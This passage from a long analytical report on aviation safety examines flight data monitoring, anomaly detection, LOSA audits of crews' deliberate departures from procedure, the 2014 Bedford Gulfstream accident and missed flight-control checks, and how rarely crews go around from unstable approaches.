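LOF with the higher threshold looks best, but the test favoured it. The researchers set the threshold using the same flights they tested it on. The experts looked first at the 26 flights above the threshold, then at the 20 highest-scoring flights below it. They presumed that the other 69 flagged flights were normal, and they did not review the 559 that no method had flagged, so any anomalies among those 559 would not count against any method. Even in this test, LOF found only three more anomalies in 674 flights than fixed limits did, and it added one false alarm.

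A larger NASA test produced weaker results. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation*, Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used 160-second recordings of 16,000 approaches. They trained neural networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct recordings of normal flights. A flight that a network reconstructs badly probably differs from those it was trained on. Across six versions of the method, 50 to 63% of the flights flagged for late flap deployment had actually deployed their flaps late, and the networks found 54 to 85% of the late deployments. For speed anomalies, about half the alarms were correct, but the networks found fewer than 9% of the anomalies. An airline would take a large risk by replacing its fixed speed limits with this method.

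The share of a detector's alarms that are genuine also depends on how common the events are in the test data. Xu and colleagues combined their 282 hard landings with 422 normal ones, so hard landings made up 40% of the sample. If a hypothetical detector caught 90% of hard landings and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones, about 92% of its alarms in that sample would be genuine. Applied to all 37,929 flights, the same detector would raise nearly 1,900 false alarms, and only about 12% of its alarms would be genuine.

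Anomaly detection has a more basic limitation for detecting drift, because it compares flights with other flights. If every crew gradually starts landing longer, a long landing becomes normal and the software stops flagging it. An airline could instead train the software on flights from a fixed earlier period and track how many later flights it flags. The earlier flights would then serve as a baseline, like a fixed centre line on a control chart, so their quality would be critical. The Malta group's follow-up, *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), trained neural networks on flights that the adjusted LOF method had classed as normal. Any bad habit in those flights would have become part of what the networks learned as normal.

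### Pooling data across airlines

One airline may have too few flights to a particular airport to detect a change there. Suppose an event occurs on 0.1% of landings and the rate then doubles. Confirming the change takes about 23,500 landings from before it and as many from after it. An airline with 2,000 landings a year at that airport would need almost 12 years to collect each set, while a group of airlines with a combined 100,000 landings a year there would need less than three months.

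US airlines pool their data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry developed together. Operators can submit summary FOQA data each month, and ASIAS combines these with other government and industry sources, including voluntary safety reports. The FAA states that the participating operators account for 99% of operations in US airspace. That figure may be several years old, because the FAA describes the programme as 11 years old in the same passage, and it began in 2007. Operators can also take part by sharing other kinds of safety information, so ASIAS does not necessarily hold recorded data from 99% of flights.

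Pooling data from several airlines helps to locate a problem as well as detect it. If one airline's aircraft arrive too high at a runway and other airlines' don't, that airline should look at its own training and procedures. If every airline's aircraft arrive too high, the likely cause is the design of the approach or the way controllers handle the traffic. Airlines and officials also discuss such findings at closed meetings called InfoShare.

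Small operators have the most to gain from pooling data. In 2004, the Flight Safety Foundation was preparing a trial for corporate aircraft, whose operators often have only one or two aeroplanes and so cannot build up enough data alone. An outside company would process the recordings, remove identifying details and combine the data. Each operator could then compare its flying with that of similar aircraft elsewhere.

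Airlines set their own event limits, so adding up their exceedance counts can combine different things under one name. Pooling therefore requires applying common definitions to the recorded values. Removing identifying details from pooled data also makes it harder to ask a crew what happened.

### What recordings leave out

FDM shows what the aircraft did and how the pilots used the controls, but not why they used them that way. Xu and colleagues are trying to close part of this gap. Their system gives a large language model a summary of the last 30 seconds before touchdown and the result from a conventional statistical classifier, then prompts it to explain the landing in terms of pilot actions. The explanation might connect a hard landing to a late change in pitch. It could not establish whether the pilot was tired, had misjudged the height or was copying a habit common in the fleet, because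 the recorded parameters don't contain that information.

The 70-metre shift in touchdown point could likewise have several causes, each needing a different correction. Pilots might be touching down farther along the runway to reach a convenient exit, or because a new training course encourages gentler landings. They might also be carrying extra speed because controllers want aircraft to keep moving.

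The gatekeeper can ask a crew about their flight, but usually does so only after an exceedance. Most of the pilots whose landings moved the average stayed well inside the limit, so nobody would contact them. Voluntary reports can supply some of their reasons, if the pilots noticed they were landing differently. LOSA observers can listen to the approach briefing, note what controllers asked for and question the pilots. They also see deviations from procedure that flight data doesn't record, such as a missing callout. If recordings show longer landings at one airport, the airline can send observers on flights there, then use later recordings to check whether its correction returned the average to its earlier level.

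## How often do crews knowingly depart from procedure, and does it matter?

Observers judged that crews deliberately departed from procedure at least once on about half of the flights in the largest collection of LOSA data. The LOSA Collaborative holds this archive, which combines its audits of different airlines. The published rates come from 2006 and 2013.

Merritt and Klinect reported on 4,532 flights that observers watched during 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats per flight. Bad weather and air traffic control each accounted for about a quarter of the threats, and crews handled about 90% of threats without making an error as a result. They made about three errors per flight on average, although observers saw none on 20% of flights. Crews failed to detect or respond to about 45% of these errors. A third of flights had at least one undesired aircraft state,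 most often an incorrect system setting.

Only about 25% of errors led to another error or an undesired aircraft state, so at least 20% of all errors went uncorrected but had no recorded effect. Procedural errors, such as missed callouts and checklist mistakes, made up about half of all errors but slightly less than a quarter of those with consequences. These shares imply that roughly 12% of procedural errors had consequences, compared with more than half of aircraft handling errors.

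Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reported newer figures from a talk by James Klinect, chief executive of the LOSA Collaborative. The archive then held more than 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines, going back to 1996. Observers recorded a deliberate departure on 49% of flights and checklist errors on 26%. The most common deliberate departures included omitting altitude callouts, running checklists from memory and starting taxi duties while the aircraft was still on the runway. Some crews also continued an approach when the rules required them to break it off.

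| | 2002 to 2006 | 1996 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights observed | 4,532 | more than 20,000 |
| Average errors per flight | 3.0 | at least 3.5 (calculated) |
| Flights with any crew error | about 80% | nearly all |
| Flights with an undesired aircraft state | about a third | about 35% |
| Flights with a deliberate departure | not given | 49% |

The 3.5 figure is the lowest average consistent with the error rates Klinect gave for flights with and without deliberate departures. Crews may have made more errors in the later audits, or observers may have become better at spotting them. The archive also included many more airlines by then, which may have changed the average. These possibilities can't be separated using the table. The later archive also appears to include the earlier flights, which would make the two columns overlap.

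The LOSA Collaborative reports that the archive passed 25,000 observations in 2016, but the 2013 rates appear to be the latest it has made public, so it is unclear whether crews still deliberately depart from procedure on half of flights. Klinect described such departures as a way to measure an organisation's procedural drift, but that would require rates from different years. Since 2017, American Airlines has run a continuous LOSA, which collects observations all the time instead of every few years.

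### Do deliberate departures lead to other errors?

Klinect's main finding was that crews who deliberately departed from procedure also made more unintentional errors. Flights with no deliberate departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Undesired aircraft states also became more frequent as deliberate departures increased. The number of threats was about the same in all three groups, so the difference is not simply due to some flights having more problems to deal with.

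A departure can cause an error. A pilot who runs a checklist from memory may forget an item, and a captain who skips a briefing may leave the first officer without a plan. Klinect said that about 20% of deliberate departures were mismanaged, meaning that they led to another error or an undesired aircraft state. If each of these caused one more error, a departure would add an average of 0.2 errors. Flights with one departure had 1.8 more unintentional errors than flights with none. The links that observers recorded therefore explain only about a ninth of the difference, unless a single departure often caused several errors. Observers may also miss indirect effects, such as an error late in the flight that a proper briefing would have prevented.

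Another possibility is that some crews are less careful in general. Suppose that two-thirds of crews average 0.35 deliberate departures and 1.6 unintentional errors per flight, while the other third average 2.2 and 8.4. Within each group, deliberate departures occur at random (following a Poisson distribution) and have no effect on the number of unintentional errors. Under these assumptions, 49% of flights would have at least one deliberate departure, as in the archive, and the averages would be almost identical to Klinect's:

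| Deliberate departures on the flight | Unintentional errors in the archive | Unintentional errors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Two or more | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The example shows that the whole association could arise even if no departure ever caused an error, though it does not prove that the archive contains two such groups. If departures do not cause errors, a deliberate departure would still be a useful warning about the crew or the airline, but forcing crews to follow the procedure would not by itself reduce their other errors. Klinect also reported that crews with poor or marginal ratings for monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states. This is consistent with some crews being weaker in general, though the same observer rated the crew and recorded its errors.

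That overlap is also a problem for the main finding. The two groups in the example could equally be strict and lenient observers. The threat counts are a partial check, because an observer who noticed more of everything would presumably have recorded more threats too. But an observer who saw a captain ignore a rule might watch that crew more critically and record more of its errors without recording more threats.

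The coding rules also complicate the comparison. Klinect said that when a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, observers record a single deliberate error. This removes several errors from the unintentional count, which makes the association look weaker. But crews who make many errors also have more chances to repeat one and have it recorded as deliberate, which makes the association look stronger. The published averages don't show which effect is larger.

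### Air Mobility Command's audits

The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, which flies transport and tanker aircraft, drew a more reassuring conclusion from its own audits. Cord and Powell (2024) analysed 700 LOSA observations from 2019 to 2023 in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*. Observers recorded a deliberate departure on 40% of flights. Most departures involved checklists or the division of duties between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. Crews mismanaged at least one departure on 10% of flights, but the mismanaged departures rarely led to an undesired state.

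Cord, an officer in the command's flight safety office, and Powell, its LOSA contractor, argued that leaders should treat deliberate departures as a sign of a flawed process. They reported that the findings had led the command to simplify checklists, improve aircraft systems and change procedures. A year earlier, *Redefining Acceptable Risk When the Status Quo is a No Go* (2023), also published in the command's safety magazine, The Mobility Forum, had grouped the same behaviour with groupthink and the normalization of deviance.

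The Air Force results are closer to Klinect's than the difference in tone suggests. Of the Air Force flights with a deliberate departure, 25% had at least one that the crew mismanaged. In Klinect's archive, crews mismanaged 20% of deliberate departures. At that rate, the chance of a mismanaged departure is 20% on a flight with one departure and 36% on a flight with two, so the Air Force figure falls between these values. The comparison is rough, because Cord and Powell describe mismanaged errors as ones the crew did not recognise, trap or correct, while Klinect judges them only by what followed. Cord and Powell also did not report whether flights with deliberate departures had more unintentional errors, so their study does not test Klinect's main finding.

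Observers also can't easily tell from 700 flights whether a departure is harmless. Suppose pilots select the wrong runway in the flight computer on one approach in 200, and the required cross-check catches 95% of these mistakes. Crews that always make the check will leave a wrong entry uncorrected on one approach in 4,000. Skipping the check raises that rate to one in 200, which is 20 times as high. Yet if the crews on all 280 flights with a deliberate departure had skipped this check, observers should have expected only one or two uncorrected entries, with a 25% chance of seeing none.

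### Drift, excess procedure or useful adaptation

Klinect illustrated his concern with a Boeing 777 on approach at 2,800 feet. Air traffic control told the crew to maintain 160 knots. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet. The first officer offered to change the selected speed from 126 knots to 160, but the captain insisted on the lower speed and never told the controller. The observer recorded an intentional speed deviation.

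In Klinect's view, departures of this kind can look minor individually but become serious when they add up to a culture of noncompliance. He said every airline should ask how far it lets its pilots drift. The 777 case also fits Snook's account of practical drift. Controllers assign speeds to keep aircraft apart and rely on crews to fly those speeds. A captain who ignores several such instructions without trouble may conclude that they are optional, and then ignore one when another aircraft is close behind. According to AeroSafety World, United Airlines' safety leaders also described noncompliance in general as a serious obstacle to reducing accident risk further.

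The same event could also point to a problem with the procedures. The captain had two instructions that were hard to follow together, and he gave priority to a stable approach. If many crews at that airport cannot maintain 160 knots and still be stable by 1,500 feet, the airline and air traffic control should change what they ask for. Merritt and Klinect had described deliberate departures as "often proven shortcuts" that crews use to work more efficiently, and wrote that high rates can indicate that an airline has too many procedures. So Klinect can warn about drift without blaming the pilots.

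Safety-II, an approach associated with the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, poses a broader challenge. Hollnagel uses the term Safety-I for the traditional study of accidents, errors and other failures. He wrote that safety management should instead "ensure that as much as possible goes right" (quoted in Broderick, 2021). On this view, people keep complex systems working by adjusting to conditions that no procedure fully covers. If so, an observer who records only the adjustments that break a rule or end badly will miss much of how crews keep flights safe.

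Supporters of Safety-II generally do not want to abolish the older methods. *From Safety I to Safety II White Paper* (2022) recommends keeping most of them and also studying frequent events and what goes right. In *Safety II White Paper*, a 2024 study for the research organisation MITRE, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues also present Safety-II as a complement to the FAA's existing approach. They argue that some precursors of accidents will always exist because people vary in how they work.

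The Flight Safety Foundation adopted similar ideas in its Learning From All Operations initiative and called for a "fundamental shift" towards learning from routine operations as well as from failures (Werfelman, 2021). LOSA and flight data monitoring already cover routine flights, so the main change would be in what people look for on those flights.

In *Learning From All Operations Conceptual Framework*, Blajev (2022), a director at the foundation, describes an aircraft that climbs to or near the maximum altitude for its weight and the conditions. Turbulence or a change of wind then sets off the stall warning, which tells the crew that the wings may soon lose lift. The crew descends and continues the flight safely. A LOSA observer could record the turbulence as a threat and would look for a crew error. Blajev also considers how the crew moved away from the limit, and the pressure to fly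 efficiently, which can take aircraft close to it. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how cost and workload push practice towards the edge of safe operation. The example also shows that studying normal work need not mean approving of it, because a crew can recover skilfully from a situation that the airline should make less common.

### What American Airlines observes when things go well

American Airlines has gone further than most in collecting data on these ideas. In 2018 it started a Learning and Improvement Team (LIT), whose observers ride in the cockpit as LOSA observers do but record examples of what the company calls resilient behaviour. The team groups these examples under learning, planning, adapting and coordinating. It divided the groups into 27 specific behaviours, called proficiencies, such as sharing knowledge, changing the automation when conditions change, or asking the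 other pilot for help.

According to American Airlines' *Charting a New Approach* (2021), the first 100 observations produced 2,052 examples of behaviour, nearly half of them coordination and only 7% learning. The team cautioned that pilots coordinate mainly by talking, which observers can hear, whereas learning is often hard to see. In 58% of cases, the observer saw no outside pressure prompting the behaviour. Weather and air traffic control were the most common pressures, and also the most common threats in more than 3,000 of the airline's LOSA observations.

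Captains showed more of these behaviours than first officers, especially when the captain was flying. The totals were lowest when the first officer flew and the captain monitored. Broderick reported that in a later survey, captains were five times more likely to prefer the monitoring role. The airline used the results to develop leadership and mentoring training for its pilots. An error count might not have shown this pattern, because a captain who contributes little while monitoring has not necessarily broken a rule.

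The airline reports that when its team checked the data, it removed 110 entries because they showed only that a crew had followed standard operating procedures. The remaining examples therefore do not measure compliance, although Broderick described the programme as focusing on adherence to procedures. A high count does not necessarily mean that the flight was safer, either. Talkative crews give observers more to record, and a difficult flight gives a crew more reasons to adapt.

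American also published a test of how far observers agree, which the main LOSA guides lack. Four observers coded the same two written flight reports. All four chose the same proficiency in only 27% of cases, and at least three did in 42%. These figures imply that two observers picked at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was higher on the four broad groups, where all four observers agreed in 48% of cases and at least three in 87%. Two of the observers had only two or three months' experience, and the more experienced pair agreed on nearly everything. The team then wrote a detailed codebook, after which it had to correct only about 15% of the entries by newly trained observers. That suggests better coding, although it is not a second test of agreement. Because the original test used written reports, it did not show whether two people in the same cockpit would notice the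 same things.

One LOSA observer who helped check the data concluded that nobody could make both kinds of observation at once. The team's two senior members, who had both come from LOSA, agreed and said it had taken them about six months to change how they looked at a flight. American therefore began recruiting LIT observers from outside LOSA and kept both programmes.

The airline also holds private conversations with pilots, which it calls Shop Talks. One standard question is about an event that required significant adaptation or in which the pilot "could not follow standard procedures exactly". Pilots can explain why they departed from procedure, whereas a LOSA observer would have to interpret the departure. But like incident reports, their answers are likely to miss departures they have come to see as normal.

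### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Drift, excess procedure and adaptation can all contribute to the same departure, so the useful question is how much each contributes at a particular airline. Someone who favours one explanation would collect different information from someone who favours another:

| Explanation | What to record | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Each departure and what followed from it | Departures from an unchanged procedure become more common, and undesired aircraft states increase with them |
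| Excess procedure | How many crews skip each step, and which mistakes the step catches | The airline removes a step, and departures fall without an increase in errors |
| Adaptation | The conditions, the crew's reasons and the remaining safety margin | Crews that depart keep a larger margin than crews that follow the procedure in similar conditions |

The archive contains little evidence that adaptation is the main explanation. If crews mostly departed from procedure to cope with unusual problems, the flights on which they did so should have had more threats than other flights, but they had about the same number. Many of the common departures from procedure also look more like ways to save time or effort than responses to a problem. But threat counts are a crude measure of difficulty, and some departures may still be sensible adaptations. The similar counts are consistent with both drift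 and excess procedure, since crews could take a shortcut on an ordinary day because they have become careless or because the step is of little use.

The existing narratives describe each flight in order, so analysts could use them to test whether deliberate departures from procedure lead to errors. They could take flights on which the crew first deliberately departed from procedure during the descent, and count the unintentional errors before take-off. If these crews had already made more errors than crews that never departed from procedure, the later departure could not have caused those early errors. The difference would have to come from the crew, the circumstances or the observer. If the extra errors appeared only after the departure, the case for a causal effect would be stronger, though a sudden rise in workload could still produce both.

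An airline could test whether observers' opinions affect the result by putting two observers on the same flight. One would record only deliberate departures and the other only unintentional errors, without comparing notes. If the association between departures and errors became much weaker than when one person recorded both, the observer's impression of the crew probably influenced the original figures considerably.

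The best way to test whether a procedure is excessive would be to change it. An airline could shorten a checklist in one fleet, leave it unchanged in another, and audit both fleets before and after. Departures should fall in the first fleet simply because skipping the deleted steps no longer breaks a rule, so the important result would be whether unintentional errors and undesired aircraft states stayed level compared with the other fleet. Air Mobility Command's simplified checklists could have been such a test, but Cord and Powell gave no rates from before and after the change.

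A third fleet could keep the long checklist and receive training in using it properly. If departures cause other errors, better compliance in that fleet should reduce those errors too. The errors could continue despite better compliance if departures are simply more common among weaker crews. To confirm a fall in the share of flights with a deliberate departure from 49% to 39%, the airline would need about 380 observations of each fleet in each period. That is about twice the size of an average whole-airline audit in the 2002 to 2006 archive, so a continuous programme would suit the test better.

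Observers would still judge both the departures and many of the results. Recorded flight data measure more independently whether aircraft came closer to their limits. Because LOSA is anonymous, an airline can't match an observation to the recording of the same flight, but it can compare trends in the observations and recordings for each fleet.

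## What drift have flight recorders revealed?

Some steps in a procedure leave a trace in the recorded data, so an analyst can tell whether the crew carried them out and doesn't have to rely on an observer's opinion. Before take-off, for example, pilots have to move the flight controls through their full range to check that nothing is blocking them. A fatal accident in 2014 led the US business aviation industry to measure how often crews skipped this check. Recordings have also revealed a sudden change in how airlines flew their approaches in 2020, and poor responses by business aircraft crews to terrain warnings.

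### Flight-control checks

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, after its crew abandoned the take-off too late. All seven people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*.

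The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds still a parked aircraft's elevator, ailerons and rudder (the surfaces that steer it). They skipped the flight-control check that would have revealed the mistake. A mechanical link between the lock and the throttles was supposed to stop the throttle levers at 6 degrees, but when investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the levers moved three to four times as far. The captain discovered during the take-off run that he could not move the controls. The crew could have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the take-off within about 11 seconds of his first remark about the lock.

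The accident fits Rasmussen's account of why people inside a system do not notice drift. The crew habitually skipped one defence, and neither Gulfstream nor the FAA had discovered that a second defence did not work as intended. Each earlier flight had ended safely because the pilots had remembered to release the lock.

The quick access recorder on the aircraft in the Bedford accident held data from the previous 175 take-offs. Investigators found that the pilots had made a complete check of the flight controls before only two of them and a partial check before 16, so about 90% had no check at all. According to AIN's *NTSB Docket on Bedford Accident Details Crew Actions* (2015), investigators counted a check as complete if the elevator, ailerons and rudder each moved from stop to stop at some point between the recorder's power-up and take-off.

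A contract pilot who had flown with the crew told investigators, by contrast, that the captain completed the flight-control checks before each of their flights, though without a formal item-by-item checklist (AIN, 2015). He may have been on the few flights that included a check, or the captain may have been more careful with him than with his usual colleague. Either way, his account would have been a poor guide to the captain's normal practice.

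The NTSB called the omission habitual. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the take-offs with a check in order, which makes it possible to see whether the habit changed:

| Take-offs, in order | Complete or partial checks | Share of take-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 15 to 108 | 6 | 6% |
| 109 to 175 | 4 | 6% |

Both complete checks came in the first 14 take-offs. The boundary after the 14th is convenient for showing the change, but a more neutral division into quarters gives a similar result. Eleven of the 18 checks fall in the first quarter, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if the checks were scattered at random. The crew's practice therefore seems to have drifted early and then stayed at its new level for about 160 flights. It is impossible to tell from these data whether the early checks were the crew's older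 practice or a brief improvement.

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a US trade body, to find out how common the problem was. The NBAA gathered anonymous data from operators' flight data monitoring programmes and published the results in 2016 as *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff*. The study covered 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types, from January 2013 to December 2015.

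Analysts had to decide how much movement counted as a check, because recorded positions are never exact. Sensors have errors, and mechanics can adjust the controls only within certain tolerances. For each surface, the analysts calculated the smallest recorded movement that was equivalent to full deflection. A check of that surface was valid if the recorded movement exceeded this minimum in both directions. A flight was compliant if it had valid checks of all the surfaces that the manufacturer wanted checked. It had a partial check if only some were valid, and no check if none were.

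| | Flights | Share | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial check | 22,458 | 15.62% | 11.36% (January 2013) | 19.61% (August 2015) |
| No check | 2,923 | 2.03% | 0.91% (October 2014) | 6.29% (January 2013) |
| Either | 25,381 | 17.66% | 13.35% (October 2014) | 21.99% (June 2013) |

The partial checks are harder to interpret than the missing ones. A check would count as partial if the pilot moved the rudder almost to its stop, and it might also count as partial if the pilot moved it fully but too briefly for the recorder to capture the extreme position. A record showing no valid movement of any surface is much less likely to result from measurement error.

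The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it. The NBAA suggested that crews may have reacted to the NTSB's preliminary report, which came out two weeks after the crash. If so, the effect wore off, since the share reached its lowest point five months after the accident and had risen to 2.03% by the end of 2015.

Total noncompliance hardly changed, averaging 17.66% up to the release of the final accident report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it. This comparison only tests the effect of the final report, because the earlier period includes more than a year of flights after the crash. But the monthly figures also suggest a steady rate. The two categories add up to 17.65% for January 2013, and the total for December 2015 was 17.66%.

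Total noncompliance was about the same in January 2013 and December 2015, but the share of noncompliant flights with no check at all fell from more than a third to about one in nine. An operator that tracked only the total would have missed this shift from no checks to partial ones. With about 4,000 flights a month, chance would typically move the total by only 0.6 percentage points if flights were independent, yet it ranged between 13% and 22% over the period. Crews may have changed their habits temporarily, or different aircraft may have supplied the data.

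The sample was also unusual because it came from operators with a flight data monitoring programme, which only 1% of business aircraft operators had at the time. Operators that choose to monitor themselves are probably more careful than average, so the rate across business aviation may have been higher.

An average also doesn't show how many crews had the problem. The 2.03% of flights with no check could come from nine of the study's 379 aircraft, if those nine were flown like the Bedford Gulfstream, with no check before 90% of take-offs, and every other crew always made at least a partial check. It could also come from hundreds of crews who each forgot once in 50 flights. The first case calls for finding and talking to a few crews, while the second suggests a weakness in the checklist or in training.

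The magazine Flying pointed out that anonymity made it hard to learn why crews skipped the check. An operator that can talk to its own pilots may find the reason quickly. David Miller of the pilots' association CJP told the NBAA (2023) about an operator whose data showed that its pilots consistently floated along the runway before touching down. The pilots had an unwritten contest to see how many passengers would applaud a soft landing. When the operator asked, they acknowledged that this could be unsafe and stopped.

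### Unstable approaches

An approach can be unstable in several ways, whereas a control check is either complete or not. Airlines set their own limits for approaches. *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues from the FAA and NASA, lists eight typical criteria, compared here with those the LOSA Collaborative uses for its archive. A "dot" is a mark on the cockpit display that shows how far the aircraft is from the radio beams leading to the runway.

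| | Typical airline limits | LOSA archive |
|---|---|---|
| Height below which the limits apply | 1,000 feet in instrument conditions, 500 feet in visual conditions | The same |
| Speed | From 5 knots below the reference speed to 10 or 20 above | From 5 knots below the target speed to 10 above |
| Descent rate | No more than 1,000 feet a minute | The same |
| Vertical path | Within 1 dot | Within 1 dot |
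| Sideways position | Within half a dot or 1 dot | Within 1 dot |
| Engine power | Above idle and suited to the conditions | Not listed |
| Configuration | Wheels down, flaps set for landing, spoilers armed | Not listed |
| Bank | Less than 25 degrees, with wings level by 300 to 500 feet | Not listed |

Klinect said in a 2013 talk, reported by Werfelman, that observers recorded an unstable approach on 4% of the flights in the LOSA archive. The crew broke off the approach (a go-around) in 3% of these cases and continued to an uneventful landing in 87%. In the other 10%, the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline. The archive holds more than 20,000 flights, so these rates imply roughly 800 unstable approaches, 24 go-arounds and 80 poor landings. Chance alone could put the measured go-around rate between about 2% and 4%.

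Four years later, the Flight Safety Foundation published almost the same rates in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. Blajev and Curtis (2017) reported that 3.5 to 4% of all approaches were unstable and that crews went around from about 3% of the unstable ones. Klinect was one of their sources, so the match is weaker confirmation than an independent result would be. They also spoke privately to organisations that had tracked go-around compliance. Most gave rates of 3 to 5% and said their rates had long been in that range, although a couple of airlines reported nearly 100%.

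Most airlines require a go-around if even one limit is broken below the set height, so a 3% rate means crews almost never follow the procedure. Blajev and Curtis concluded that noncompliance had been steady for many years. If that is right, the gap between procedure and practice is very large but not currently growing. But the evidence for a steady rate consists mostly of these private accounts, and the definitions vary. According to the same report, the FAA's data-sharing programme, ASIAS, counts an approach as unstable only if it breaks more than two limits, so an approach that breaks one can require a go-around under an airline's rules without appearing in the ASIAS count.

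The go-around rate is much higher in voluntary reports. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, took a random sample of 95 reports of unstable approaches that US airline pilots had filed between 2012 and 2016. Crews had gone around in just under 37% of them. If the true rate was 3%, pilots were about 19 times as likely to report an unstable approach they broke off as one they continued. An airline that relied on these reports would greatly overestimate how well its crews followed the rule.

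The danger of continuing an unstable approach is harder to establish than how often crews do it. Klinect reported a poor landing after 10% of unstable approaches but gave no equivalent figure for stable ones. He linked 30% of unstable approaches to a threat such as bad weather or a demanding instruction from air traffic control, and attributed the rest to poor hand flying.

Blajev and Curtis estimated that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions in a 16-year study that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But excursions are only one kind of approach and landing accident. According to the same report, they make up 33% of all accidents, so preventing 83% of them would prevent about 27% of all accidents. Elsewhere in the report, they apply a figure of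 more than 80% to all approach and landing accidents, which would support the larger estimate, so it is unclear how many accidents go-arounds could prevent. Better compliance with the rule to go around from unstable approaches would prevent only some of these, because just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach.

Going around also carries risks. Flight crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft performance limit. A rule that requires too many go-arounds could therefore replace one risk with another.

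Campbell and colleagues tested whether the usual limits are stricter than necessary. In the first two of three simulator experiments, airline pilots started from various unstable positions and had to land every time. The researchers made the task deliberately hard, with turbulence, a wet runway and no automation. They measured whether the aircraft touched down near the centreline, between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the runway threshold, and at a descent rate of no more than 6 feet a second. In the combined results, lowering the decision point from 500 feet to 300 made little difference to the landings, but lowering it to 100 feet made a significant difference.

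The researchers proposed checking the approach at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet, letting the crew correct it after the first two checks and requiring a go-around only if it was still unstable at 300. A crew that was slightly fast at 500 feet but back within limits at 300 would then comply. The pilots in the simulator had no passengers or schedule to consider, and the researchers advised reading the results conservatively. Even so, the experiments suggest that some of the 97% of crews who continue unstable approaches are breaking a rule without losing much safety margin. An airline could find out how many by using its own recordings to separate the approaches that crews corrected by 300 feet from those that stayed unstable to the runway.

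### Why crews and managers accept the gap

The Flight Safety Foundation commissioned the Presage Group, a consultancy, to survey pilots about their decisions, and 2,340 pilots from airlines around the world completed the survey. Presage randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both an unstable landing and a go-around in the previous five years to describe their most recent example of one or the other, so differences between the two groups should reflect the flights they described rather than how cautious the pilots were.

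Blajev and Curtis reported these results for the two groups. The scores run from 1 to 6.

| | Went around | Continued to land |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Was able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Was tired | 2.75 | 2.92 |
| Was confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Flew in visual conditions | 73% | 85% |
| Had a contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |
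| Later thought the decision was wrong | 1.43 | 4.15 |

The differences in tiredness and confidence were not statistically significant, so neither explains why crews continued. The pilots who continued had better conditions on average, saw less risk and had less help from their colleagues. Across the whole survey, 56% of the pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make it, compared with 13% of those who described continuing. Fewer than half of the pilots who continued said that their company reprimanded crews for unstable approaches.

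In a second experiment, pilots considered a hypothetical approach and said how large a deviation would make them go around at different heights. On average, they thought the aircraft should be on the correct path by about 800 feet, but they thought they could still correct its speed and descent rate at about 500 feet. Many pilots evidently saw the official limits as too strict, which fits the simulator results. But they may also have come to see the deviations as normal, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage. The survey results fit both explanations, because pilots would regard the approach as manageable in either case.

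The pilots' memories may also have been biased. They were describing flights from about three years earlier on average, and they knew how each had ended. That knowledge could have led those who went around to remember the approach as risky and those who landed safely to remember it as manageable. Pilots assigned to describe a go-around also made up only 16% of the sample, compared with 36% for those assigned to describe a landing. If the researchers meant to divide them equally, many more must have dropped out of the go-around group, which would undermine the random assignment.

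A separate survey asked airline managers how often their crews complied. Only 164 of the 880 people who visited the survey site completed it, and the researchers analysed 128 responses. The average estimates were far above 3%:

- 34 managers estimated the industry's compliance rate, at an average of 20%.
- 54 managers estimated their own airline's rate, at an average of 34%.
- 54 managers, not all the same people, gave the rate that their airline's flight data programme showed, at an average of 44%.

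Blajev and Curtis took these answers as evidence that managers did not know their own data. That is plausible, especially since 91% of the managers worked at airlines with a flight data programme, and more than half of those could not or did not give a rate from it. But the researchers did not see the airlines' data, so they could not check the answers. Some of the high figures may have been correct, since a couple of airlines had reported nearly full compliance. Others may have been based on a looser definition of an unstable approach.

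The survey also found that the managers most worried about go-around compliance more often could recommend changes to the policy but not make them. An airline can therefore have the recordings and someone who understands them, while the people in charge don't know that crews rarely follow the rule.

### The rise in unstable approaches in 2020

In the first half of 2020, flight data revealed a change in landing approaches while it was still under way. IATA's Flight Data Exchange database pools anonymous recordings from many airlines. According to ICAO, participants submit data at least monthly, and the programme applies the same event definitions to every participant's data.

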